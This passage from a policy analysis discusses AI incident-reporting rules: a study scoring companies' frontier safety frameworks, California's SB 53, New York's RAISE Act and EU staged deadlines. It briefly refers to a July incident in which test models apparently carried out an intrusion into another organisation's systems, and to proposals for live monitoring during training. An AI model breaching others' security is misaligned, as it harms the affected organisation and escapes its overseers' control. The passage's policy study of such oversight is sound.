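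One missed incident is enough to show that a rule has a gap, but ten cases cannot show how often it misses incidents. Even if the framework had correctly classified ten randomly chosen incidents, its error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers chose these ten to cover different kinds of risk, not at random. The cases are also not fully independent, since the two Russian ones share an entry in the incident database.

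It is also hard to say what a correct classification would be, because the researchers both wrote and applied the criteria, and no outside panel decided beforehand which incidents deserved escalation. The deepfake and chatbot cases reached only level 3 in every category of harm, below the threshold of 4, and passed only when the researchers assessed many cases together. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. The findings about SB 53 and the AI Act are more reliable because they rest mainly on the wording of the laws.

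### What companies promise in their own frameworks

SB 53 leaves most of the detail about escalation to the companies. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave each company a percentage on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

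The median score for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. The frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or could veto it, and used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. An on-call responder could not tell from such a framework whether to stop a run. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that combined the best governance practices of all 12 would have scored 75%, so companies could make much of the improvement just by copying competitors.

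The scores measure a company's written commitments, not what it does in practice. A company with an excellent on-call team but a vague document would score badly, and a detailed document could earn a good score despite a weak team. The scoring also involves judgment, but readers can check it against the published reasons.

OpenAI has since become more specific, adding a 30-minute rule in August and an internal framework for faster incident reporting in September. Stelling and colleagues had found that some companies weakened their commitments without explaining why. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days.

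The law may also discourage precise promises, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. If OpenAI put its 30-minute rule into its framework, a late pause could be a violation. A company that promised only to "consider" a pause would be hard to penalise. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting a minimum standard for everyone.

### The dispute over short deadlines

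New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations over the RAISE Act, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

The best argument for a short deadline is that other organisations may have the same problem. Anthropic checked its own tests only after OpenAI's public disclosure. If OpenAI had told only California, on the last permitted day, Anthropic might not have checked until August. But an earlier report to a state office might not have helped, because reports are confidential and the laws provide for passing them to other government bodies, not to other developers. A short deadline warns other companies sooner only if officials can pass on the essential facts.

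Opponents can point out that early reports are often incomplete or wrong, as Anthropic's July account was. Both American laws deal with this by letting developers amend a report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also quotes a statement by New York's governor that developers may describe the limits of their knowledge when an outsider has modified their model. It would be sensible to let developers describe those limits in every first report.

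A short deadline can also distract the people who are containing the incident. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, the 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, while OpenAI staff were still shutting down models. California's 15 days would have ended on 4 August, six days after staff found the last model. But a report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Someone who isn't working on containment could write that in an hour or two. Deciding whether the incident qualifies may take longer, and a clearer definition would help with that more than extra days would.

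Broader definitions would produce more reports, but probably still a manageable number. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year and an official spent one day on each incident, the work would take 800 days a year, which fewer than four full-time officials could handle.

A brief notice within 72 hours followed by a fuller report seems better than a single report after 15 days. The EU code already works in stages, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. New York's rule for when the reporting period starts is also better than California's. In California, the period starts only once a company has "discovered" an incident, which gives the company a reason to delay concluding that one occurred. In New York, it also starts when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred.

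A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer isn't monitoring its models. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This rule would have covered the tests that led to the July intrusion. It would need to specify live monitoring, because otherwise a developer could comply by reading the records weeks later.
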